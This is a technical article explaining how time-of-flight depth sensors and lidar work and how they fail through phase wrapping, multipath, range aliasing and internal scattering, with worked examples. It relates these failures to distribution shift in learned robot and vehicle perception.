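# Time-of-flight sensor failures as a model for distribution shift in robot and vehicle perception

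## How time-of-flight sensors measure distance, and what distribution shift means

A time-of-flight (ToF) sensor emits light and measures the distance to an object from the light's travel time. Robots, phones and cars use these sensors, usually with infrared light, to map rooms, find obstacles and avoid collisions. The sensors fail in three ways that engineers understand well: light reaches a pixel by more than one route, sunlight overwhelms the signal, or a target is so far away that the sensor reports it as near. Learned perception, which is software trained on examples to judge distance or spot obstacles, can also fail when the conditions of use differ from those of its training, a difference that machine-learning researchers call distribution shift. No published work appears to use the sensor failures as a general template for the learned ones, so whether studying the first helps us understand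 the second is an open question.

Time-of-flight (ToF) sensors calculate distance from the time τ that light takes to reach a target and return, using d = cτ/2, where c is the speed of light. Light travels 30 cm in a nanosecond, so measuring depth to within a few centimetres requires timing finer than a nanosecond (Horaud, Hansard and colleagues, 2020, *An Overview of Depth Cameras and Range Scanners Based on Time-of-Flight Technologies*). Direct ToF sensors time the return of short pulses. Indirect ToF sensors emit continuous light of varying brightness and infer the travel time from the delay in that variation.

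### Indirect time of flight

The light of an indirect ToF sensor brightens and dims as a wave. Its modulation frequency f is the number of times this happens in a second, typically tens of millions. Horaud and colleagues write the emitted power as

s(t) = a₁ + a₂ cos(2πft)

and the power that returns to one pixel as

r(t) = A cos(2πft − φ) + B, with φ = 2πfτ.

The phase φ is the returning wave's delay as a fraction of a cycle, and the sensor uses it to calculate distance. The amplitude A measures how much of the sensor's own light came back. The offset B comes from ambient light, which the sensor did not emit. *Time of the Flight of the Gaussians* (2025), a paper on reconstructing moving scenes, gives the amplitude as A = s·r/d², where s is the emitted intensity, r is the reflectivity of the surface and d is its distance. Black cloth nearby and a white wall further away can therefore return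 the same amplitude, so amplitude alone is a poor guide to distance.

The pixel does not record the wave itself. It multiplies the incoming light by a shifted copy of the emitted wave and adds up the product over many cycles. The result is a single number, the correlation

C(ψ) = (a₂A/2) cos(ψ + φ) + a₁B,

where ψ is the chosen shift. The sensor takes this number at shifts of 0°, 90°, 180° and 270°, which gives the samples C₀, C₁, C₂ and C₃. In one pixel design, four electronic shutters open in turn, each for a quarter of a cycle, and feed four charge stores. The sequence repeats up to hundreds of thousands of times before read-out, to raise the signal above the noise.

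Subtracting samples half a cycle apart cancels the offset: C₀ − C₂ = a₂A cos φ, and C₃ − C₁ = a₂A sin φ. The rest is trigonometry:

φ = arctan[(C₃ − C₁) / (C₀ − C₂)]

A = (1/a₂) √[(C₃ − C₁)² + (C₀ − C₂)²]

B = (C₀ + C₁ + C₂ + C₃) / (4a₁)

d = cφ / (4πf)

Labels for the samples vary between papers, but *SweetFruit* (2026), a mobile system that estimates the sugar in fruit, still uses the same four measurements and final formula.

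If a sensor modulates its light at 30 MHz and faces a wall 2 m away, the 4 m round trip takes 13.3 nanoseconds, which is 0.4 of a modulation cycle, or 144°. If the correlation swings 100 units above and below an offset of 300, the four samples, C₀ to C₃, are about 219, 241, 381 and 359. The differences are C₃ − C₁ = 118 and C₀ − C₂ = −162. Their signs place the phase between 90° and 180°, and their ratio puts it at 144°. A full cycle corresponds to a distance of c/2f, here 5 m, so the measured distance is 144/360 of 5 m, or 2 m. If steady sunlight adds 500 units to every sample, the differences and the distance stay the same, but the subtraction cannot remove the random noise that the extra light adds.

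In real devices, the emitted wave is never a perfect cosine, so the estimates swing above and below the true distance in a regular pattern called wiggling. Because the pattern repeats, a look-up table can correct this error. *VisionSIM* (Jungerman, Sadekar and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulator of robot sensors that models each sample as the ideal correlation scaled by the strength of the return, plus ambient light and noise. It then passes the total through a function that represents the electronics' limits, such as rounding and saturation. Equations like these, which predict the sensor reading from the scene and the sensor's properties, are called a forward model.

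### Direct time of flight

A direct ToF sensor fires a pulse of light lasting a few nanoseconds and times the light that returns. Most such sensors detect the light with single-photon avalanche diodes (SPADs), which produce an electrical pulse when a single photon arrives and time the arrival to within a few tens of picoseconds. Because any one photon may have come from the sun, the sensor fires many pulses and counts the arrivals in narrow time bins to form a histogram.

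*FoveaSPAD* (2024), a paper on making these sensors more efficient, models the photon count in each bin as a Poisson random number. After C pulses, the average count in every bin is CΦ_bkg, where Φ_bkg is the background per bin per pulse. The bin that matches the true distance has an additional CΦ_sig from the laser. Ambient photons therefore form a flat floor and laser photons form a peak, whose time t gives the distance d = ct/2, where c is the speed of light. A real pulse spreads over several bins, so the software slides the pulse's known shape along the histogram and takes the position of the best match, which is called matched filtering.

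The AMS TMF8820, a small commercial sensor used in the experiments in *Using a Distance Sensor to Detect Deviations in a Planar Surface* (2024), has nine pixels in a 3×3 grid. Each pixel fills a histogram of 128 bins, and each bin covers about 1.2 cm of depth. A proprietary algorithm on the chip then reduces each histogram to one distance, which discards information. Each pixel of a miniature sensor typically covers a cone of 10 to 40 degrees, which can contain several surfaces. In *Efficient Detection of Objects Near a Robot Manipulator via Miniature Time-of-Flight Sensors* (2025), the on-chip distances were insufficient for detecting objects near a robot arm, so the researchers used the histograms instead. Much larger sensors work on the same principle. *A 320x240 SPAD dToF Flash LiDAR sensor combining TDC and multi-time-gating* (2026) describes a chip with a range of 108 m that repeats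 its measurement more often as the background light increases.

Lidar is the usual name for a laser ToF sensor that outputs 3D points. A scanning lidar sweeps its beams across the scene. Velodyne's HDL-64E, for instance, spins 64 lasers and their detectors on one head and collects over 1.3 million points a second. A flash lidar has no moving parts. It spreads one pulse over the whole scene and records the reflected light on an array of detectors.

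### Uses in robots, phones and vehicles

Indirect ToF works mostly indoors, at distances from a few centimetres to several metres. Pulsed sensors work better outdoors because each pulse is briefly much brighter than the background light, and some have a range of kilometres. Their uses differ accordingly. In *Large Language Models and 3D Vision for Intelligent Robotic Perception and Autonomy*, Mehta, Sharma and Thiyagarajan (2025) list gesture recognition, indoor navigation and obstacle detection as uses for ToF cameras, which produce a depth map, an image with a distance at each pixel. They call lidar standard for autonomous driving, and it is also used for outdoor mapping and on mobile robots. Their table of sensors gives a range of 0.5 to 3.86 m for Microsoft's Azure Kinect, an indirect ToF camera, in its narrow-field mode, and about 100 m for Velodyne's VLP-16 lidar. Phone makers include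 ToF cameras mainly to help photo software distinguish the foreground from the background.

The division by range is becoming less strict at short range, where SPAD sensors are now small and cheap enough to mount along a robot's arm. Jungerman and colleagues observe that makers of solid-state lidar for vehicles are rapidly adopting SPAD arrays. Hesai, a Chinese lidar maker, shipped about 729,700 units in the third quarter of 2026, including about 638,100 for driver assistance and 91,600 for robots, according to 刘 (2026), in *第三季度营收同比增长34.3%，激光雷达出货量同比增长超六成*.

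### What the distance formula takes for granted

Both methods give the right distance only under certain conditions:

- Each pixel has one return path. All the light it measures went straight to one surface and straight back. The histogram model of *FoveaSPAD* includes this as an explicit assumption.
- The signal stands far enough above the background and the noise, and the total light does not saturate the detector.
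- The target lies within the unambiguous range, the greatest distance a sensor can report before readings repeat. For indirect ToF this is c/2f. For direct ToF, the echo has to return before the next pulse leaves, which puts the limit at half the distance light travels between pulses.
- The scene holds still during the measurement. The four-sample formula treats the samples as simultaneous, but a camera that takes them one after another needs 120 raw frames a second to deliver 30 depth images.

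The calculation does not include a check that these conditions hold. Any four numbers yield an angle unless both differences are zero, and almost any histogram has a tallest bin. When a condition fails, the formula still returns a distance in metres that looks like any other. This is a flagged error if the sensor marks the measurement as invalid or uncertain, perhaps because the amplitude is low, and a silent error if the sensor reports the wrong distance as valid.

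### What learned perception takes in and puts out

A neural network is a function with many adjustable numbers that training sets using examples with known answers. A depth network takes an image and outputs a distance for every pixel. The image may be an ordinary photograph, or it may be raw samples or a flawed depth map from a ToF sensor. Mehta and colleagues describe networks that learn the typical pattern of multipath error in depth images and then remove it. An obstacle detector takes camera images, lidar points or both, and outputs a list of objects, each with a box for its position and size, a class such as "pedestrian" and a confidence score.

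Here x is the input and y is the right answer. P(x) is how often each input occurs, and P(y|x) is how likely each answer is given that input. Training fits the network to the pairs of x and y in the training data. A network, too, will usually return an answer when the input is unlike anything in that data.

### The kinds of distribution shift

Distribution shift, also called dataset shift, is a difference in the joint distribution of inputs x and outputs y between training and test. This standard definition comes from *Dataset Shift in Machine Learning* (Quiñonero-Candela, Sugiyama and colleagues, 2009). In *A unifying view on dataset shift in classification* (2012), Moreno-Torres, Raeder and colleagues found half a dozen other names for the same idea and recommended that researchers settle on "dataset shift". The joint distribution can be factored in two ways, P(x,y) = P(y|x)P(x) = P(x|y)P(y),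 and the kinds of shift differ in which factor changes.

In covariate shift, P(x) changes while P(y|x) stays the same. Suppose a network is trained to compute depth from the four samples in offices with pale walls, then used in a garage full of black tyres. Its inputs now include low amplitudes that were rare in training, but the phase still determines the distance, so the correct depth for any given set of samples is unchanged. In the opening chapter of the 2009 book, Amos Storkey argues that covariate shift does not harm a model that has P(y|x) right everywhere, but it can harm one that is only roughly right. For example, a straight line fitted to curved data can fit well on average but badly in the region where the new inputs fall.

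In prior shift, P(y) changes while P(x|y) stays the same. For example, a network that sees only the phase at 30 MHz can't tell a target at 1 m from one at 6 m, because both give a phase of 72°, one full turn apart. If 99 out of 100 such targets in the training rooms stood at 1 m, then 1 m is the best answer. If the sensor is then moved to a hall where three quarters of them stand at 6 m, each distance still produces the same reading, but the best answer to 72° becomes 6 m. Storkey warns that when the answer causes the input, a change in P(y) also changes P(y|x), so the learned relation no longer holds. Anyone who knows the new P(y) can easily correct for this by substituting it for the old one in Bayes' rule.

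In concept shift, P(y|x) changes while P(x) does not, so the same input now has a different correct answer. For problems in which the answer causes the input, Moreno-Torres and colleagues define it as a change in P(x|y) with P(y) constant. Users of the SR4000, an indirect ToF camera that Horaud and colleagues describe, can choose a modulation frequency near 30 MHz or near 15 MHz. A phase of 144° means 2 m at 30 MHz and 4 m at 15 MHz. A network trained on raw samples at 30 MHz would therefore report half the true distance at 15 MHz, even in the same scenes. Storkey uses a separate term, domain shift, for cases in which the measuring system changes but the underlying quantity does not. His chapter opens with the example of a camera company that has developed recognition software for its own cameras and wants to sell it for use on others.

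Definitions of covariate shift differ. Moreno-Torres and colleagues use the term only where the input causes the answer, as when a cardholder's behaviour determines whether there is fraud. They use prior shift only where the answer causes the input, as when a disease causes symptoms. In depth sensing, the true distance produces the reading, so the answer causes the input and the garage example would not count as covariate shift under their definition. *SHIFT15M* (2021), which accompanies a dataset of fashion images, defines covariate shift without a causal condition, so the example does count under that definition. Two factors can also change together. Moreno-Torres and colleagues thought such cases were rarer and considered them impossible to solve.

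An engineer cannot always tell from the data which kind of shift has occurred. *Invariance assumptions for class distribution estimation* (2023), a theoretical paper, finds that under its assumptions, prior shift and covariate shift cannot be distinguished from data alone. Telling them apart requires knowing how the data were generated. For a ToF sensor, the forward model provides much of this knowledge. Its equations give the reading for each distance under given lighting and settings, so an engineer can work out in advance what a new modulation frequency or brighter sunlight will change. A depth network trained on photographs also depends on which rooms, streets and objects its makers happened to include, which sensor equations do not describe.

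## Range ambiguity: when far objects read as near

Range ambiguity is the easiest of the three sensor failures to predict, because it follows directly from the distance formula. An indirect ToF sensor measures an angle, and angles repeat after every full cycle. Putting φ = 2π into d = cφ/(4πf) gives the unambiguous range:

d_max = c/(2f).

Beyond d_max the reported distance starts again from zero, which is phase wrapping. Horaud and colleagues write the true distance as

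d = d_ToF + n·d_max, with n = 0, 1, 2, …

where d_ToF is the distance the sensor reports and n, the wrap count, is the number of full cycles it has missed. Engineers call the search for n phase unwrapping. The count can differ from pixel to pixel, so in one image of a corridor the nearby floor may have n = 0 and the far end n = 3.

A lower modulation frequency gives a longer range but a coarser measurement. A small phase error δφ causes a depth error of cδφ/(4πf), so a one-degree phase error shifts the depth by 2.1 cm at 20 MHz and 0.7 cm at 60 MHz. Conventional sensors cannot modulate above about 200 MHz because of the depth at which silicon absorbs photons. In *Centimeter-Wave Free-Space Time-of-Flight Imaging* (2021), Baek, Walsh and colleagues avoided this limit by modulating the light optically before it reached the detector, at 10 GHz and more, and resolved depth to less than 30 micrometres.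 But at 10 GHz the readings repeat every 1.5 cm, or about 67 times in the first metre.

### Combining several frequencies

The usual way to get both range and precision is to measure at more than one frequency, as Atalar, Van Laer and colleagues (2018), in *A Time-of-Flight Imaging System Based on Resonant Photoelastic Modulation*, explain. Suppose a sensor uses 20, 50 and 60 MHz:

| Modulation frequency | Unambiguous range | Reading for an object at 8 m | Reading for an object at 16 m |
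|---|---|---|---|
| 20 MHz | 7.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |
| 50 MHz | 3.0 m | 2.0 m | 1.0 m |
| 60 MHz | 2.5 m | 0.5 m | 1.0 m |

For the object at 8 m, the readings at 20 and 60 MHz agree with each other and are both wrong. They agree because 7.5 m is exactly three times 2.5 m, so a sensor with only those two frequencies would have no sign of trouble. The 50 MHz reading exposes the error. To correct it, the software lists every distance that could have produced each reading:

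- 20 MHz: 0.5 or 8.0 m
- 50 MHz: 2.0, 5.0, 8.0, 11.0 or 14.0 m
- 60 MHz: 0.5, 3.0, 5.5, 8.0, 10.5 or 13.0 m

Only 8.0 m is in all three lists. The lists stop at 15 m because it is the shortest distance that equals a whole number of wraps at every frequency (two at 20 MHz, five at 50 MHz and six at 60 MHz). In general, the combined range is c/(2g), where g is the greatest common divisor of the frequencies, here 10 MHz.

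An object at 16 m is 1 m past this combined range, so it reads 1.0 m at every frequency. Because the three readings agree perfectly, the software reports an object 1 m away and gives no warning. The agreement check, which caught the problem at 8 m, makes this wrong answer look trustworthy.

### How noise turns into a jump of metres

Comparing lists for every pixel is slow, so many sensor drivers use a shortcut based on the Chinese remainder theorem. In units of half a metre, the 50 MHz reading repeats every 6 units and the 60 MHz reading every 5. An object at 8 m is 16 units away. Dividing 16 by 6 leaves a remainder of 4 (the 2.0 m reading), and dividing it by 5 leaves 1 (the 0.5 m reading). Because 5 and 6 have no common factor, 16 is the only whole number below 30 that leaves both remainders.

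Real distances are rarely whole numbers of units, but the leftover fraction is the same in both readings, so it cancels when the driver subtracts one from the other. The two wrap counts must therefore satisfy

6n₅₀ − 5n₆₀ = (0.5 − 2.0)/0.5 = −3,

and within 15 m the only solution is n₅₀ = 2 and n₆₀ = 3. Both give 8 m.

With noise, the right-hand side is no longer a whole number, so the driver rounds it. Rounding gives the correct integer as long as the error in the difference between the two readings is less than 0.25 m. Suppose the 60 MHz reading is 15 cm too short, at 0.35 m, and the 50 MHz reading is 15 cm too long, at 2.15 m. The right-hand side becomes −3.6, which rounds to −4, and the solution changes to n₅₀ = 1 and n₆₀ = 2. The two distances become 5.15 m and 5.35 m, so the sensor reports about 5.25 m for an object at 8 m, an error of 2.75 m.

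The 20 MHz reading would prevent this mistake, because 5.25 m is far from both of its candidates. It makes a wrong count less likely, but the range remains 15 m. Whether the extra reading helps depends on how the software uses it. Järemo Lawin, Forssén and Ovrén (2016), in *Efficient Multi-Frequency Phase Unwrapping using Kernel Density Estimation*, point out that the remainder method unwraps the frequencies one after another, so it carries an early mistake into the later steps. They also describe phase noise as roughly inversely proportional to the signal's amplitude. Since amplitude falls with the square of the distance, the far and dark surfaces that most need unwrapping have the noisiest phases, and sunlight adds more noise.

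### Letting neighbouring pixels vote

Järemo Lawin and colleagues worked with Microsoft's Kinect v2, an indirect ToF camera that measures at 16, 80 and 120 MHz. It takes three samples at each frequency, nine in all, and its combined range is 18.75 m. Their method replaces the chain of roundings with a comparison of many candidates:

1. For each pixel, the software considers 30 combinations of wrap counts. These cover every distance up to 18.75 m, with extra combinations near the wrap points, where noise can push a count up or down by one.
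2. It unwraps the three phases with each combination and averages the resulting distances, giving more weight to the more precise frequencies.
3. It scores each combination by how badly the three phases disagree, using J = Σ ε²/σ², where each ε is the mismatch between two frequencies and σ is the mismatch expected from noise. A low J means good agreement. The software usually keeps the two best combinations.
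4. The candidates of the surrounding pixels then vote. A neighbour's candidate at distance t′ supports a candidate at distance t by the amount exp(−(t − t′)²/2h²), which is large only if the two distances are close. The constant h sets how close. Votes count for more if they come from nearby pixels, consistent phases and strong signals.
5. The candidate with the most support wins. If even the winner has little support, the software leaves the pixel blank.

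The total in step 4 is a kernel density estimate. The vote chooses between candidates without blending them, so each pixel keeps its own measurement and the vote does not blur the depth map.

In the main test, a lecture hall up to 14.6 m deep, the researchers counted a pixel as correct if it came within 30 cm of the true distance. They compared the methods at settings where 1% of pixels were wrong. Voting got 73% of pixels correct, against 48% for libfreenect2, an open-source driver that uses the remainder method. Microsoft's software, which discards everything beyond 8 m, reached about 35%. These figures imply that voting left roughly a quarter of the pixels blank and libfreenect2 about half, so most of the gain came from recovering measurements that libfreenect2 had discarded. The improvement was smaller in a kitchen no more than 6.7 m deep.

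All the scenes with measured results were less than 18.75 m deep, so the experiment did not test objects beyond the combined range. Voting should not help with those. If a whole wall stands 1 m past the limit, every pixel on it has the same wrong candidate at 1 m, so the vote among neighbouring pixels favours that distance.

### Averaging and signal strength

Averaging does not remove a wrap. The object at 8 m reads 0.5 m at 60 MHz in every frame, so a thousand frames also average to 0.5 m. Averaging before unwrapping does help with wrong wrap counts caused by noise. Järemo Lawin and colleagues relied on this when they combined many frames from the same position to produce their reference distances. Averaging the computed distances instead can make the error worse. At 30 MHz, the phase from a wall exactly 5 m away fluctuates around a full turn, so the readings alternate between almost 5 m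 and almost 0 m. Their mean is 2.5 m, where there is no object.

Signal strength can help identify a wrapped reading. An object at 8 m returns 1/256 of the light that the same surface would return from 0.5 m, and few ordinary materials are dark enough to return so little at 0.5 m. A sensor that rejects weak signals will therefore discard many wrapped readings without detecting the wrap itself. Signal strength is much less useful when the ratio of true to reported distance is smaller. At 30 MHz, an object at 9 m reads as 4 m, and its signal is only about five times weaker than the same surface would return from 4 m. A dark cupboard at 4 m could easily return a signal that weak.

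### Unwrapping from a single frequency

A measurement at one frequency does not determine a pixel's n, so other information is needed. Many methods assume that surfaces are smooth. Suppose a 30 MHz camera looks along a floor and neighbouring pixels read 4.8, 4.9, 0.0 and 0.1 m. A smooth floor would not jump 5 m towards the camera, so the software adds one wrap to the last two readings and gets 5.0 and 5.1 m. A popular variant, which Järemo Lawin and colleagues describe, also assumes that reflectivity is locally constant. Under that assumption, if the last pixel were at 0.1 m, it would be about 2,400 times as bright as the pixel at 4.9 m.

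These assumptions fail at the edges of objects. If a person stands 2 m from the same camera, in front of a wall at 6.5 m, the wall reads 1.5 m. The smoothest interpretation puts the wall half a metre in front of the person, when it is actually 4.5 m behind. Reflectivity helps little, because the person's clothes and the wall may not reflect equally. Smoothness also can't determine the overall distance. If the wall fills the whole image, 1.5 m, 6.5 m and 11.5 m are equally smooth answers. A single photograph has a similar ambiguity, because a small room seen from nearby can look the same as a large one seen from further away.

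A second viewpoint can resolve range ambiguity by adding another measurement of depth. *Depth Fields* (2015) uses ToF images captured from several positions and roughly estimates depth from the apparent shift of objects between them. That estimate determines how many times the phase has wrapped. The paper demonstrates this only on synthetic data, and calibration required picking out a continuous line along a side wall.

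Baek and colleagues' measurements wrapped too many times for the usual methods, so they trained a neural network on simulated measurements of varied scenes to choose the wrap count for each pixel. The network uses the fact that neighbouring pixels tend to have related counts. It outperformed both conventional and learned alternatives in simulation and in experiments. But where the measurements allow several counts, a network like this has to choose based on what was common in its training scenes, and the best choice could be different in rooms with a different layout. This is the same prior shift as in the earlier example, where a phase of 72° meant 1 m in one building and 6 m in another. Hand-written smoothness rules have the same weakness in principle, but people can read them and work out which scenes will break them.

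Wrapping is unusual among perception errors because the forward model gives the complete set of possible mistakes. At 30 MHz, apart from noise, a wrapped reading differs from the true distance by a multiple of 5 m.

### Late echoes in pulsed lidar

Pulsed lidar has the same ambiguity, although it has no phase to wrap. The sensor times each echo from the most recent pulse. If an echo arrives after the next pulse has left, the sensor times it from the wrong pulse and reports a distance that is too short. A lidar that fires a million times a second has a limit of 150 m, because light travels 300 m between pulses and has to go out and back. *Unambiguous Range Extension for Doppler Single-Photon Lidar* (Kitichotkul, Rapp and colleagues, 2026) describes the trade-off. Firing faster improves accuracy by returning more photons in the same time, but it shortens the range the lidar can measure without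 ambiguity. RIEGL, a maker of laser scanners, gives a limit of 500 m at 300,000 pulses a second and notes that its ground-based scanners routinely measure farther.

Echoes from beyond the range limit are usually too weak to detect, except those from very bright targets, especially retroreflectors, which send light straight back to its source. *Origins and mitigations of some automotive pulsed lidar artifacts* (Shand, 2020) singles out the resulting false ranges, known as range aliasing, among the faults of vehicle lidars. *Use of Extended Detection Periods for Range Aliasing Detection and Mitigation* (Shand, 2022), a patent owned by the self-driving car company Waymo, gives the example of a lidar that detects echoes for 400 nanoseconds after each pulse, for a range of 60 m. The echo from a retroreflective motorway sign 80 m away takes 533 nanoseconds to return. It arrives 133 nanoseconds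 after the next pulse, so the sign appears to be 20 m away.

Repeating the measurement does not reveal the ghost. With evenly spaced pulses, every echo from the sign arrives 133 nanoseconds after the latest pulse, so the false points at 20 m form a convincing object. Timing the echoes from the previous pulse puts the points at 80 m, where they form an equally convincing one. Signal strength is little help either, because the ghost appears only when the echo is strong.

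The patent's remedy is to wait longer for echoes after some pulses. If the lidar occasionally waits 666 nanoseconds, its range for that pulse is 100 m and the sign appears at 80 m. The software can then choose the 80 m interpretation for the other pulses too. A bright enough target beyond 100 m could still cause a ghost, and each long wait delays the next pulse.

Uneven pulse spacing avoids the long waits. Suppose the gaps between pulses are 400, 420 and 380 nanoseconds. The echoes from the sign now give distances of 20, 17 and 23 m when timed from the latest pulse, but they all give 80 m when timed from the pulse that caused them. *Light Detection and Ranging (LIDAR) Device Range Aliasing Resilience by Multiple Hypotheses* (2020), another Waymo patent application, combines varied timing with several candidate distances for each echo. *Temporal Jitter in a LIDAR System* (Pacala, 2022), a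 patent application from the lidar maker Ouster, similarly varies the interval from shot to shot, which also reduces interference from other pulsed light sources.

Airborne surveys face the same problem and previously had to avoid range ambiguity altogether, according to Rieger (2014) in *Range ambiguity resolution technique applying pulse-position modulation*. Rieger instead varied the timing of the pulses so that software could match each echo to the pulse that caused it. In *Combined range ambiguity resolution and noise reduction in lidar signal processing*, Arisholm, Skauli and Landrø (2018) plot a tentative point for every pulse that could have caused an echo and keep the points that cluster in space. This also removes noise, even when false detections far outnumber real ones.

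Motion complicates these methods because a moving target changes the delay while the lidar is still collecting echoes. Kitichotkul and colleagues compared three pulse patterns that extend the range: a sequence of different pulse rates (which the Chinese remainder theorem can resolve), random pulses, and several regular pulse trains sent at once. They adapted all three to moving targets by estimating distance and speed together. In laboratory experiments with considerable background light, they measured distance to within a centimetre and speed to within 5 cm/s. A scanning lidar on a car may not collect as many echoes from one object as these experiments did. A thin post that returns a single echo forms no cluster, so uneven pulses cannot show which pulse hit the post.

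## Multipath: when light takes more than one route

Multipath interference occurs when light reaches one pixel by several paths of different lengths, for example straight from a wall and also by way of the wall next to it. The distance formula assumes one path, so it turns the mixture into one distance. The error depends on every surface that sends light towards the pixel, so it can be almost any amount, whereas a wrapped reading is wrong by a whole number of known steps.

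### Adding two returns

The wave that returns to a pixel has an amplitude A and a phase φ. Engineers draw it as an arrow of length A pointing in the direction φ, which they call a phasor, and write it as the complex number A·e^(iφ). When two waves of the same modulation frequency arrive together, they add up to a single wave. Its phasor is the two arrows laid end to end:

z = A₁e^(iφ₁) + A₂e^(iφ₂), where φ₁ = 4πfd₁/c and φ₂ = 4πfd₂/c.

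The four samples give the length and direction of z, and the sensor converts the direction to a distance. Suppose the second return is ρ times as strong as the direct one and would, on its own, read x metres farther. It then turns the phasor by

δ = arctan[ρ sin Δ / (1 + ρ cos Δ)], where Δ = 4πfx/c,

and the distance error is cδ/(4πf).

Take a surface at 2.0 m and a second return of 0.3 relative strength whose path reads 1.0 m longer. At 20 MHz, where a full turn corresponds to 7.5 m, the two arrows are 48° apart. Their sum points 10.5° past the direct return, so the sensor reports 2.22 m. At 60 MHz a full turn is only 2.5 m and the same two returns are 144° apart. The sum is now 13.1° off, which is a larger angle but a smaller distance, and the reading is 2.09 m. Other path lengths give other errors:

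| Extra distance of the second path | Error at 20 MHz | Error at 60 MHz |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 m | +1.2 cm | +1.2 cm |
| 0.5 m | +11 cm | +10 cm |
| 1.0 m | +22 cm | +9 cm |
| 1.5 m | +30 cm | −9 cm |
| 2.5 m | +35 cm | 0 |

With 1.5 m of extra distance, the 60 MHz reading is too short, even though the extra light travelled farther than the direct light. This happens when the extra distance is more than half the unambiguous range. At 60 MHz, that limit is 1.25 m. Beyond it, the second arrow is more than half a turn ahead of the first, so it pulls the sum backwards. *SPUMIC*, Kirmani, Benedetti and Chou's paper on correcting multipath, states that a two-path reading always lies between the two distances, but this is true only below the limit.

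A second return with 0.3 times the strength of the first can turn the phasor by at most 17.5°, the angle whose sine is 0.3. That limits the error to 36 cm at 20 MHz and 12 cm at 60 MHz. Raising the frequency therefore reduces the maximum error but causes more phase wrapping. The limit no longer applies if the indirect light is stronger than the direct light, as it can be when a dark object stands beside a white wall.

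### Averaging and comparing frequencies

As with wrapping, averaging does not remove the multipath error, because the error is the same in every frame while the sensor and the scene are still. If noise scatters single readings by 1 cm, the average of a thousand frames varies by only about 0.3 mm, but it is still wrong, at 2.22 m. An engineer who checked only the spread of the readings would miss the error.

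*Resolving Multi-path Interference in Time-of-Flight Imaging via Modulation Frequency Diversity* (2014) shows that taking more samples at the same frequency doesn't help either, because with sinusoidal modulation the reflections merge into a single complex number. In the example, the 20 MHz samples exactly match those from a single surface at 2.22 m that returns 22% more light. A check that rejects weak signals would accept this reading because the signal is stronger than it should be.

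Measuring at a second frequency can reveal the error. A single surface gives the same distance at 20 and 60 MHz, apart from noise and calibration errors, so readings of 2.22 m and 2.09 m cannot both come from one surface. Matching readings are weaker evidence that there is only one path, because when a second path is only 5 cm longer, both frequencies give the same error to within a fraction of a millimetre.

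The disagreement can also cause errors in phase unwrapping. Suppose a sensor uses 50 and 60 MHz with the remainder method, and a surface at 2.0 m also produces a second return, 0.8 times as strong as the direct one, on a path that reads 1.3 m longer. The 50 MHz reading becomes 2.42 m and the 60 MHz reading 1.82 m. The 0.60 m difference exceeds the 0.25 m that the method tolerates. The rounding step then gives −1, and the only wrap counts that match it within 15 m are four at 50 MHz and five at 60 MHz, so the sensor reports the surface at about 14.4 m.

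### Corners and other diffuse surfaces

In the corner of a room, each wall reflects light onto the other. A pixel that looks at one wall also receives light that bounced off the second wall, so the sensor measures the surface as too far away and the corner loses its sharp edge. Kirmani and colleagues simulated a wedge between 3 and 6 m away and found that the error grew towards the fold and then shrank again. It shrank because the indirect light, though strong near the fold, travels hardly any farther there than the direct light. Curved objects can look flatter for similar reasons.

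Some cameras discard such measurements. *Evaluation of the Azure Kinect* (Tölgyessy, Dekan and colleagues, 2021) reports that multipath in corners leaves invalid pixels in that camera's depth image. Its tests on a plain reflective plate up to 3.5 m away confirmed the maker's figure of less than 11 mm of error. That figure is a poor guide to errors in corners, because a flat plate facing the sensor produces almost no multipath from the scene.

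Errors measured in corners are harder to compare between cameras because they depend on the angle, colour and size of the walls as well as on the camera. *A Comparative Error Analysis of Current Time-of-Flight Sensors* (Fürsattel, Placht and colleagues, 2015) tested eight cameras, the largest comparison among these sources, but left out scene multipath for this reason. The researchers thought a fair, standardised test of it would be a large project in its own right.

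### Glass and mirrors

A pane of glass reflects some light and lets the rest through to whatever is behind it. An indirect ToF sensor adds the two returns and reports one distance, which may match neither surface. With a mirror, nearly all the light takes a single bent path. If a mirror is 3 m away and reflects a chair 2 m from it, the sensor places the chair 5 m away, behind the mirror. Because there is only one phasor, measurements at every frequency give 5 m, and comparing them doesn't reveal the error. Tölgyessy and colleagues found a milder version of the problem in tests of 18 materials, where a mirror-like aluminium foil gave noisier readings and a greater average distance.

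In a direct ToF sensor, paths of different lengths usually produce separate peaks in the histogram. An echo that measures 1 m farther away arrives 6.7 nanoseconds later, which is enough to separate the echoes of a short pulse. The sensor therefore avoids blending the distances, but it may report a peak where there is no object. *Ghost-FWL*, a dataset of lidar recordings with labelled false points, collects such cases from glass and other reflective surfaces. Earlier software removed these points by checking whether they fit the geometry of a dense 3D scan. That check fails on the sparse, changing scans of a moving lidar, so the dataset records the strength of the returning light over time as well as the distances of the peaks.

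### Mixed pixels at the edges of objects

A pixel at the edge of an object covers part of the object and part of the background, and the sensor combines the light returning from both. This produces false points in the empty space between the two surfaces, called flying pixels. When Tölgyessy and colleagues put a plate 4 mm thick in front of a wall, the camera placed points from the plate's edges outside the plate.

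The phasor sum shows why these points can be hard to detect. If an arm at 2.0 m and a wall at 3.0 m return equal amounts of light to one pixel, the sum points exactly halfway between their two arrows. The reading is 2.5 m at both 20 and 60 MHz, so comparing the two distances would not reveal that there is nothing there. The amplitudes differ, however, because at 60 MHz the arrows point in nearly opposite directions and mostly cancel, leaving about a third of the amplitude measured at 20 MHz. Software that also compares amplitudes could catch the error, provided that the engineer has calibrated how strongly the sensor responds at each frequency.

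### Scattering inside the camera

Light can also take extra paths inside the camera. Some of it reflects off the sensor chip, bounces back from the lens and lands on other pixels. The effect is worst when a bright object is close to the camera in front of a dark, distant background.

Fürsattel and colleagues built almost exactly that scene. A white board about 80 cm away covered the right half of the view, and a dark curtain hung about 2.5 m away on the left. By the inverse-square law, distance alone makes the curtain about ten times fainter than the board. If the curtain is also a tenth as reflective, it is a hundred times fainter, so 1% of the board's light straying onto a curtain pixel would match the real signal there. The researchers averaged 1,000 frames with the board in place and another 1,000 without it, then compared the curtain's measured distance in the two averages.

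All eight cameras showed scattering. The CamBoard nano, a small camera made for gesture control, measured the curtain's distance wrong by almost 1 m. On the Senz3D, the error shrank quickly with distance from the board's edge. Microsoft's Kinect v2 showed the strongest effect across the whole image. It measured most of the curtain at less than 80 cm, nearer than the board that caused the error. Simply mixing light from the board at 0.8 m and the curtain at 2.5 m would not normally give that result. The researchers suspected Microsoft's unpublished software for combining the Kinect's modulation frequencies. A wrong wrap count of the kind worked out above would be one possible explanation. The Fotonic E70 and the Argos P100 could filter out weak signals, and with the filter on they rejected the whole curtain.

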